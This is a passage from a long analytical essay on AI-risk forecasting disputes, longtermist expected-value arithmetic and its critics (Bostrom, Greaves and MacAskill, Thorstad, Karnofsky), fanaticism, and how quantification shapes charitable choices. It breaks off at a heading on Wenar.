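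Pinker also mocks *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker points out that its authors had called 2027 their most likely year, and that 2027 was only weeks away. He acknowledges that their median dates were later, which matters more than his tone suggests. A forecaster might give a breakthrough a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely single year is then 2027, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that the breakthrough won't arrive that year. If it doesn't, that is little evidence against her forecast.

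They also disagree about how far AI will improve, and on this Alexander has much the better record. In his October letter, Alexander goes through Pinker's earlier doubts. In 2019, around the time of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, Pinker was already sceptical that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 both men took part in a discussion of its successor, GPT-3, which couldn't reliably give the number of trophies on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also took part, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.

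GPT-4 could add the trophies. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Since then an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Pinker's doubts are now out of date, which is a reason to give less weight to his view of what AI will be unable to do next.

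Pinker's theoretical reason for doubt is that intelligence isn't a quantity that can increase without limit. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just before AI overtakes people. Even if Pinker is right that every mind has limits, an AI's limits could be far above ours.

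None of this shows that the chance of extinction is one in five. Alexander was right that AI would become more capable, but whether it will kill us also depends on what it tries to do and whether people can stop it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". One of those assumptions, that AI would keep improving quickly, has proved correct. If Alexander was unsure of it in 2022, he should now be more confident in his conclusion, but the other assumptions still need their own evidence.

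According to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. If so, they can support many of the same laws without agreeing on a figure.

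## Should tiny chances of enormous benefits decide what to do?

Some longtermists think it hardly matters whether the chance of extinction is one in five or one in a thousand. They argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than anything we could do for people alive now, because so many people could live in the future. Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculation of this kind in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

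### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom began with a future he considered modest, in which Earth supports a billion people at any one time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). Suppose someone lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected 100 million lives.

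He then estimated that if people settled space and ran conscious minds on computers, the future could contain at least 10⁵⁴ years of life. Giving this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote that cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

His own inputs give a different answer:

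10⁵⁴ years × 0.01 ÷ 100 years per life = 10⁵⁰ lives

10⁵⁰ lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

A hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰, so Bostrom's published comparison is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't help him, since it makes his case look weaker than his assumptions imply. In most practical work, people would soon notice an error this large because it would affect the result. Here, both figures far exceed anything a charity could achieve for living people, so the conclusion is the same either way and readers have little reason to check.

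### Shivani's $10,000

In their 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill posed the problem using an imaginary donor called Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to improve the world as much as she can. She could buy bed nets or pay for research on making AI safe.

The revised paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), puts the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $4,000, so Shivani's $10,000 would save 2.5 people. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would then lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, and Shivani's $10,000 would lower it by 1 in ten billion.

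The value of that depends on how many people will live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for some chance of settling space. Their most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a million years. Even on that estimate, Shivani's gift to AI safety is worth 10,000 lives, or 4,000 times as many as the nets would save.

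They made similar estimates for finding asteroids and preparing for pandemics. These are the expected lives saved per $100:

| Spending on | If 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

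AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bed nets in every column, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but asteroid spending does much worse than nets in the last column. A donor who insists on both a cautious estimate of the future population and a well-supported probability should therefore buy nets.

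The 0.1% is a modest estimate, since even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. The assumption that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in every hundred is weaker, because nobody has measured anything like it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a critic has to choose very low figures to conclude that bed nets do more good. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion prevented only 0.001% of catastrophes, then $100 for AI safety would save 0.001 lives in the last column. They consider those figures unreasonable, but say this judgment is contentious.

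### Masrani on infinite futures

Vaden Masrani criticized the 2019 draft in *against longtermism* (2020). He objected to comparing GiveWell's measurements with invented probabilities. He also argued that the expected number of future people is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures: one in which somebody shouts "1", another in which somebody shouts "2", and so on.

Masrani pictures possible futures as an endless row of balls, where the black ones are futures in which humanity dies out. If black and white balls alternate, half of them seem to be black. But if the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, two-thirds seem to be black. This rearrangement is possible because neither colour ever runs out. Since the proportion depends on the arrangement, Masrani concludes that the probability of drawing a black ball has no meaning.

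Masrani is right that we can't find a probability by counting possible futures, but people seldom try to. A baker wondering how many customers will come tomorrow also faces infinitely many futures, since any customer might shout any number. She ignores what they might shout, groups the futures by how many customers come, and gives each group a probability. If Masrani's argument undermined Shivani's reasoning, it would undermine the baker's too. The baker's estimate has better support because she has last week's sales to guide her, so the mathematical objection comes back to Masrani's complaint about data.

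Infinite values also create problems when there is no limit to how good a future could be. In a puzzle called the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. She wins 2 units of happiness if the first tails comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8 and so on). There are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite, even though three players in four will win 4 units or less.

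The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that preventing extinction clearly has infinite expected value, because people might discover how to create infinitely many happy minds. A reader called Arepo replied that every other choice would then have infinite expected value too, since some chance of that discovery remains whatever we do. Shivani would be comparing infinity with infinity, so she couldn't rank AI safety above bed nets or a holiday. She could choose whichever option made an infinite future most likely, but she would no longer be comparing expected values. Masrani's word "undefined" fits this version of the argument, but not Greaves and MacAskill's table, where all the figures are finite.

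### Fanaticism

Suppose we can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, so someone who goes by expected value will take it, and almost certainly the thousand people will die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks even the tiniest chance of a benefit above any certain good, provided the benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill, who discuss this example, think fanaticism is one of the likeliest ways for their argument for longtermism to fail.

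Rationalists have known about this problem since at least 2007, when Yudkowsky described what he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use powers from outside our world to kill an unimaginable number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars. She is almost sure he's lying, but however small a probability she gives his story, he can name a number of deaths large enough to outweigh it. Yudkowsky was confident that she shouldn't pay, but he couldn't say which principle allowed her to refuse.

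The principle is hard to find. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That looks like an excellent trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night.

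Beckstead and Thomas call a person reckless if she accepts every trade. If she stops at some point, she avoids recklessness only by refusing that trade however many years the devil adds, which they call timid. The only other alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. A critic of Yudkowsky's argument about dust specks may have to say something similar.

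Wilkinson thinks timidity has absurd results, though it sounds like the best of these options, and *In defence of fanaticism* argues for accepting fanaticism instead. On one version of timidity, each extra happy life adds less value as the total value grows, so the total can never pass a certain limit. The value of saving someone today would then depend on how many happy people have already lived. A donor choosing between bed nets and a gamble on the far future might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though neither choice could affect them.

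In Wilkinson's own example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bed nets and save a life, or fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the very distant future, with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson argues that she should accept gambles like this if the chance of success is above zero. Many people would rather consult the archaeologist than let a child die for research that will almost certainly fail.

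A simpler proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. Shivani could then ignore AI, because her $10,000 lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. But 100,000 other donors with the same amount could ignore it for the same reason, even though their donations together would have lowered the risk by 1 in 100,000. People take precautions against much smaller risks. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a cyclist who rides 35 miles faces about a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and nobody considers it fanatical for her to wear a helmet. They tentatively conclude that fanaticism is no objection to a society spending billions on AI safety, but that the case of a single donor is less clear.

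In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers an easier response. He says that people can stop using the theory when it leads to paradox, as they did without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for the victim of the mugging, who can walk away without solving a philosophical problem. It is less helpful to an official deciding whether to strengthen a dam against a once-in-10,000-years flood, because she also faces a small chance of a great disaster and has to know whether the theory still works in her case.

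### Thorstad's three corrections

David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at the same Oxford institute as Greaves, accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he starts with Bostrom's cut in existential risk of one in 100 million. Humanity has to survive for ten million centuries to produce 10¹⁶ lives. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, it must face a risk of about two in a million or less in every century. Toby Ord puts this century's risk at about one in six. So Bostrom's "small" cut requires people to reduce the risk enormously and keep it low for a billion years, although people alive now can do little about the risk beyond this century and perhaps the next few.

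Thorstad's second correction concerns the other dangers that remain. Repairing one hole in a boat is worth less if it has twenty more. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The number of centuries humanity can expect to complete is then:

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

At ten billion lives per century, that makes 40 billion future lives, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate was 100 trillion.

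This cuts the value of Shivani's gift from 10,000 lives to about 5, compared with 2.5 for the bed nets. If her money prevents extinction this century, humanity gains this century and another four on average, or about 50 billion lives, and she has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making that difference. If the risk were 1% per century, her gift would be worth about 100 lives. On this arithmetic, a higher risk in later centuries makes it less valuable to save humanity now, although people who want money for AI safety often stress how dangerous the world is.

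Thorstad applied the same corrections to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20% per century and counted only the protection people get this century, which raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

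His third correction is about population. Greaves and MacAskill, like Bostrom, mostly ask how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people will have. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion, Shivani's gift would be worth 3 lives even if nothing else ever threatened humanity.

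The margins are so small that the choice between nets and AI safety depends on the guess about what $1 billion would achieve. If the money prevented one catastrophe in 500 instead of one in 100, nets would be the better choice under either correction.

Defenders reply that some futures are much larger than Thorstad's averages suggest. The risk of extinction might be high now but soon fall almost to zero, perhaps because people settle many planets or because advanced AI protects them. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis and agrees that it would restore the enormous figures. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity lasts long enough to reach it. Together these lower the value of preventing extinction by only a factor of 100. Shivani's gift would still be worth a trillion lives on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.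 Similarly, even if birth rates probably stay low, people might create vast numbers of conscious computer minds.

This is a strong reply for anyone who maximises expected value, and relying on a 1% probability is not fanatical. But nearly all of that trillion comes from multiplying the value of the most spectacular futures by Shivani's probability of one in ten billion, so a donor who worries about fanaticism still has the same worry. A reader called mhendric pointed out that the argument now rests on more assumptions. Before, a donor had to believe only that AI was dangerous and the future large, but now they must also believe that people can make civilisation almost perfectly safe.

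In another paper, Thorstad also argues that longtermism holds for only a few kinds of decision. In a forum discussion, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), the economist Philip Trammell said that Greaves and MacAskill had answered this claim before Thorstad made it, though he added that he wasn't defending longtermism itself. He summarised their case as being that anyone with a dollar to give can spend it on watching for asteroids, which does more than twice as much long-term good as the best GiveWell charity does in the short term. Another participant, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that most longtermists fund work on AI, so the example defends something they seldom do. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, there would also have to be about 10¹⁷ future people for asteroid spending to match bed nets, far more than Thorstad's averages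 allow.

### Cluelessness

Shivani may not even know whether her gift will help. If she goes shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, she may delay a driver who would have met his future wife that evening. That could change who is born for centuries, and one of those people might become a tyrant or a great doctor. Greaves and MacAskill think she can ignore these possibilities, because she has no reason to think either is more likely if she shops on Tuesday than on Wednesday.

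AI safety is different, because she has reasons to think her donation could help and reasons to think it could do harm. Her money might pay for research that makes AI systems obey people. The same research might make the systems more profitable and speed up the race to build them, which is roughly what Timnit Gebru accuses effective altruists of doing. These reasons don't cancel out like the effects of a shopping trip, because nobody knows that they are equally strong.

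Suppose her gift is as likely to matter as before, but might either prevent a catastrophe or cause one. If it has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming, its expected value falls from 10,000 lives to 200 on the most cautious of the three estimates. If the chances are reversed, the gift has an expected loss of 200 lives. Assuming a larger future doesn't help her, because it increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think success no more likely than making things worse. That is reasonable for many projects, but a donor has to judge each one, and she may find that informed people disagree about whether it would help or harm.

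A donor may also be unaware of what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could probably have done the most for the future by bringing the scientific revolution forward. None of them would have thought of it, and they might have paid to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the donor add one more possibility to her calculation, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and act on her best estimate.

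This lets her finish the calculation, but she still has to put a value on things she has never thought of, even though she can't tell whether they are good or bad. Greaves and MacAskill could say the medieval donor chose rationally given what she knew, which might excuse her but wouldn't have helped the people her soldiers converted.

Thorstad thinks his corrections make the problem worse. If longtermists overlooked three important factors, they have probably overlooked others, so a donor shouldn't put much trust in any current estimate. Mathers replies that some of the missing factors might raise the value of preventing extinction, and that Thorstad probably hasn't looked as hard for those as for factors that lower it.

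### Karnofsky's adjustment

Long before this debate, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, that donors should treat such estimates as evidence. They should combine an estimate with what they already believe about how much good charities usually do, and give it less weight the less reliable it is.

Suppose a donor thinks charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely they vary. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them do between 0 and 2 units. Someone then tells her that a certain charity does 1,000 units per dollar, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of 1,000. If the errors follow a bell curve too, Bayes' rule tells her to average the two figures, weighting each by 1 divided by the square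 of its standard deviation:

(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

So she should expect hardly more from this charity than from any other. Now suppose another charity has an estimate of only 10, but with an error of 2:

(1 × 1 + 10 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 2.8

She should prefer the second charity, even though its estimate is a hundred times lower. A more extreme estimate would change her view even less if its error grew with it. If the estimate were a million with an error of a million, her adjusted estimate would be about 1.000001.

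Masrani blames Bayesian reasoning for longtermists' enormous numbers. But in the donor's case, more careful Bayesian reasoning lowers the estimate, because she has to consider how likely she was to hear "1,000" even if the charity was ordinary. Shivani's table leaves out this step. Greaves and MacAskill multiply their best guesses and compare the result with a figure for bed nets based on much better evidence.

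This result depends heavily on the bell curve, however. A donor who starts with that curve is practically certain that no charity does 1,000 units of good per dollar, so a rough estimate can't persuade her. Suppose she thinks instead that 999 charities in 1,000 do 1 unit per dollar and the other one does 1,000. She then hears an estimate of 1,000 for one charity, and that estimate is ten times as likely if the charity is the exceptional one as if it is ordinary. The chance that it is the exceptional one rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and her expected value rises from about 2 units per dollar to about 11. If the exceptional charity did even more good, her expected value could rise without limit.

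Karnofsky's method can't settle whether Shivani should fund AI safety, because she first has to decide how likely it is that some projects do vastly more good than others. A longtermist can say that preventing extinction is one of these exceptional projects. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which made AI safety one of its priorities. But anyone who follows his method has to argue that a project is exceptional, and can't just multiply by a larger number of future people.

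### Bankman-Fried's bet

In March 2022, eight months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen used his podcast to ask its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything vanish. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, provided the new Earth was really separate and equally valuable. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, and suggested that he would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that he might end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

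Each bet has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, so anyone who maximises the expected number of Earths should take it every time. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything still exists is only about one in 840. After 100 rounds, the expected value is more than 7 Earths, but the chance of survival is less than one in 10²⁹. A charity that makes a hundred bets on separate projects can expect its wins to make up for its losses, but Bankman-Fried would have staked everything each time, so a single loss would have left nothing to bet with.

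His answer applied the theory correctly, which makes it good evidence against maximising expected value without any limit. Someone who refuses to play has to say that a second Earth is worth less than the first, or that avoiding ruin deserves extra weight. If she would refuse every such gamble, however large the prize, she also has to accept some of the drawbacks that Beckstead, Thomas and Wilkinson describe. Many effective altruists seem prepared to, since those surveyed in 2024 on average neither endorsed nor rejected being roughly risk-neutral. A person can refuse the bet and remain a longtermist. Greaves and MacAskill argue that someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophe has more reason to spend money on preventing one.

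The podcast is much weaker evidence about why Bankman-Fried committed fraud. He was discussing an imaginary bet, and many people have stolen from their customers without holding any theory of expected value. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm and had pleaded guilty, gave better evidence at his trial. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted that view. If she was right, his philosophy may have made the fraud easier to justify, though he may also have wanted to save his company and himself.

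Her testimony is about his attitude to rules, and a person can maximise expected value among honest options without considering theft. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill limited their claim about what people ought to do for the far future to choices that involve no serious wrong such as theft.

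## Do numbers push aside what is hard to count?

A donor who refuses to bet on tiny probabilities still has to choose between charities, and she will probably compare them by their numbers. Even if every number is accurate, she may neglect things that have none. She may give a fact more weight just because it is stated as a number. The charities she supports may start trying to improve their measured results instead of doing the good they set out to do. The researchers who advise her may have chosen their problems because they were easy to model.

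### Hotels, interns and charities

*Does counting change what counts?* (Linda Chang, Erika Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with about 23,000 people. In one of them, 1,000 people imagined booking a hotel. Hotel Luxe had five stars and cost $400 a night, while Hotel Milton had three stars and cost $100. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The researchers told everyone that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one to five, so the symbols were easy to interpret. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% chose Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

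When people have to trade one quality against another, they lean towards the option that does better on whichever quality they see as a number. The researchers call this quantification fixation, and it appeared in all eight main experiments. In the last column below, h measures the gap between two percentages. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Option | People compared | Chose it when its strong point was a number | Chose it when its weak point was a number | h |
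|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating but a higher price | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Intern better at management but worse at calculus | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
| Conference site with better connections but worse sustainability | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.38 |
| Employee likelier to advance but less likely to stay | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% | 0.48 |
| Worker better at maths but worse at a game about angles | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |
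| Park project with more benefit but less efficiency | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% | 0.23 |
| Charity with better accountability but a worse culture score | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% | 0.31 |
| The same charity, in a sample representative of the US | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.62 |

Some of these choices involved real money. In the charity experiments, the researchers gave a dollar to the charity each participant picked. In the experiment about maths and angles, participants hired a real worker and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. Maths scores predicted trivia results better than angles scores did, and participants who saw the angles scores as numbers earned 6% less.

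In the experiment about promoting an employee, a clear distortion appeared only when one quality was given as a number and the other in words. When both were numbers, 27.9% of people chose the employee likelier to advance, compared with 32.7% when both were in words, a difference small enough to be chance.

Linda Chang and colleagues think numbers have this effect because they are easy to compare. In the park experiment, some people saw scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same scores written as 51/68 and 23/92. Stating a project's benefit as a number increased support for it in the first group but not in the second, where the fractions were harder to compare. People who said they felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the effect, though skill at arithmetic made no clear difference. This should worry effective altruists, many of whom are programmers and economists,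 although the researchers didn't test them.

People can ignore a number when they have nothing to compare it with and still rely too heavily on one they can compare. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with the bird survey, in which people offered hardly more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. Each person in that survey saw only one number of birds, and few would know whether 2,000 was a lot, whereas the hotel guests knew the full range of prices.

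A donor reading about GiveWell's grants is like the hotel guests. She sees numbers for deaths and incomes, but words for the autonomy that women gain from contraception. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* describes a patient with terminal cancer who has to weigh extra months of life against their quality, and advises doctors to stress the size of whatever they can't put into numbers. An effective altruist might prefer to give everything a number, and the promotion experiment suggests this would restore the balance. But the donor might then trust a guess about autonomy as much as a count of deaths.

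### Value capture

The experiments lasted minutes, but people can live with a measure for years. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two friends. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and wouldn't go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered so much.

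C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A person who has rich and subtle values, or is still developing them, enters a setting that offers a simpler version, usually a number, and the simpler version takes over. *Value Capture* mentions students who come to care mainly about their grades and scholars who care about how often they are cited. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes the definition he gave in an interview about his new book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*. The book contrasts scores in games, which players can forget when the game is over, with the rankings and targets that stay with people throughout their working lives.

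A clear measure is easier to reason with and defend. If a professor tells a meeting that her department has risen four places in the rankings, she will probably win the argument against a colleague who says the students have become less curious. Nguyen objects that people who adopt such a measure get their values "off the rack" and stop adjusting them in light of their own experience. In a talk for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, he adds that values guide attention, so someone whose values are too clear will stop looking for anything outside them.

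Aiming at a measure does less harm when the measure is close to what people care about. John and Shelley presumably wanted to be healthy, and steps are a crude guide to health. A donor who wants fewer children to die of malaria loses much less by counting children's deaths. The danger is greater for the charity, which may count the nets it hands out because deaths are hard to observe. It could then score well even in villages where people leave the nets in their packaging, so it matters that someone goes back to see whether the nets are hanging over beds.

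GiveWell has at least noticed the problem. It lists among its mistakes the numerical ratings it gave charities from July 2009 to November 2010, which it says "confused rather than clarified" its views. It also uses two exchange rates between lives and income, which suggests that its own scale hasn't captured what is hard to count.

### Porter on why officials calculate

Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argues in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* that officials usually came to rely on calculation because outsiders didn't trust them. Many people assume instead that the officials were imitating the success of physics.

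Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. At first the Corps had considerable freedom to decide what counted as a benefit. Railway companies, electricity companies and rival government agencies then challenged its figures, and over the following decades officials developed stricter and more uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis. French state engineers also made such calculations, but they belonged to a respected elite and could rely more on their own judgement. He concludes that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide."

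GiveWell fits this history well. Its founders came from a hedge fund and had no reputation in foreign aid, so they published their reasoning and later their spreadsheets, which let strangers with no reason to trust their judgement check their sums. Porter's history suggests that relying on numbers is less arrogant than critics suppose, because the people who need them most are often those without authority. It also explains why a number can hide a judgement. The Corps still had to decide what counted as a benefit, just as GiveWell has to decide how much to value a child's life compared with income.

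### Extinction and the streetlight

Nobody can say how much better the world will be in a thousand years if schools improve now. Extinction is simpler to analyse. If everyone dies, the value of humanity's future falls to about zero and stays there, so a researcher can multiply the chance of extinction by the value of everything that would be lost. Critics may suspect that longtermists concentrate on extinction partly because it is easier to analyse, even if they could do more good elsewhere.

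Greaves and Tarsney (2023) lend this suspicion some support in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They write that trying to influence the far future generally has "a strong air of intractability". Extinction is an exception because nothing later can undo it. Most other ways of improving the far future depend on more speculative reasoning. Better education might produce voters who demand better preparation for pandemics, but nobody knows how large that effect would be. So they think the standard argument supports only "minimal" longtermism, the view that important decision-makers should direct significantly more resources to dangers from technology. This might take less than 2% of world income. They also warn that a broader longtermism could lead donors to overrate "hopelessly intractable" projects.

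Unlike the man in the joke, who has no reason to think his keys are under the light, Greaves and Tarsney have a reason to look at extinction. Extinction is permanent, which also makes it convenient to study, whereas the effects of even a successful campaign to improve people's values could fade within a generation. But it would be a mistake to treat a benefit as zero because it is hard to estimate.

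*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, illustrates how costly that mistake could be. Suppose terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If a future without that government is worth 100, the two choices come to:

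no world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

The government is worth 1 for preventing extinction, but it costs 5 by making life worse for the people who survive. Someone who follows Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would choose it anyway. (The paper assumes that a loss of 5% is too small to count as such a catastrophe.)

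Bostrom's rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or about equally excellent, because then the main gain comes from avoiding the worthless ones. The paper disagrees that futures divide this way, since a permanent dictator, for instance, might create a society of almost any quality. It advises longtermists also to work on values, institutions and the distribution of power, since advanced AI could soon fix these in place. In 2022, Eric Schliesser had similarly criticized MacAskill for neglecting institutions.

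The streetlight story also doesn't easily explain why longtermists worry more about AI than about asteroids or climate change. The evidence on AI is much weaker, so they aren't simply following the best data. They may be attracted by the last step of the calculation, in which they multiply by the value of the lost future, and that step is equally easy for asteroids and AI. The streetlight story fits AI researchers better, since nearly all the safety papers in the survey described earlier relied on automated measurements.

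### Srinivasan on what the method leaves alone

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, Srinivasan argues that effective altruists can compare small, controlled projects because they take the rest of the world as given. She begins with the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which equals one year in full health. On the scale MacAskill uses, a year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with treated AIDS as 0.9 and a year of blindness as 0.4.

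Suppose treatment raises a 40-year-old AIDS patient's quality of life by 0.4 for the next five years, then gives her another five years at 0.9. That is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, so by this measure a funder who can afford only one should cure the blindness. Srinivasan points out that such figures depend on whom researchers ask. Dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. Dialysis may be less bad than it looks, or patients may have forgotten how much better they used to feel.

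Srinivasan thinks the method becomes less useful as problems become more political. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics. He calculated that about one in thirty ambitious students on her course had become a member of Parliament, and put the expected value of her running at £8 million, which implies he valued a successful career at about £240 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone would do this calculation for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, who hopes for a world so different that people might have different values. She fears that effective altruists will therefore favour conventional careers. In her view, they treat the symptoms of poverty and ignore causes such as debt, war, corruption and the rules of international trade.

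Srinivasan concedes that effective altruists could in principle include justice or self-determination in their calculations, or even support a revolution. She notes that some were already campaigning on factory farming and immigration. Halfway through MacAskill's book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, one of the charities he recommends.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan replied in 2016 that a person who wants to help can decide only what she will do, not what her state or class will do. That is true, but people can also join parties and unions, where what each member achieves depends on the others. In 2018 the philosopher Brian Berkey argued that effective altruists are already committed to changing institutions if that would do the most good. Srinivasan had granted this, but she doubts that they would recognise such a case, because the most ambitious political changes are the hardest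 to quantify.

Srinivasan's claim that effective altruism "leaves everything just as it is" was too strong as a description of the whole movement even in 2015, when Open Philanthropy was already funding work on criminal justice reform and immigration policy. It is less accurate now. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that grew out of effective altruism, tests the paint on sale in poor countries and presses governments to set and enforce limits on lead. Its first success was in Malawi. But limiting lead in paint is a political reform whose effects are unusually easy to measure. Effective altruists have found it much harder to estimate the value of a stronger trade union or a fairer debt agreement, so her criticism still holds on this point.

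### Wenar on the harms of aid

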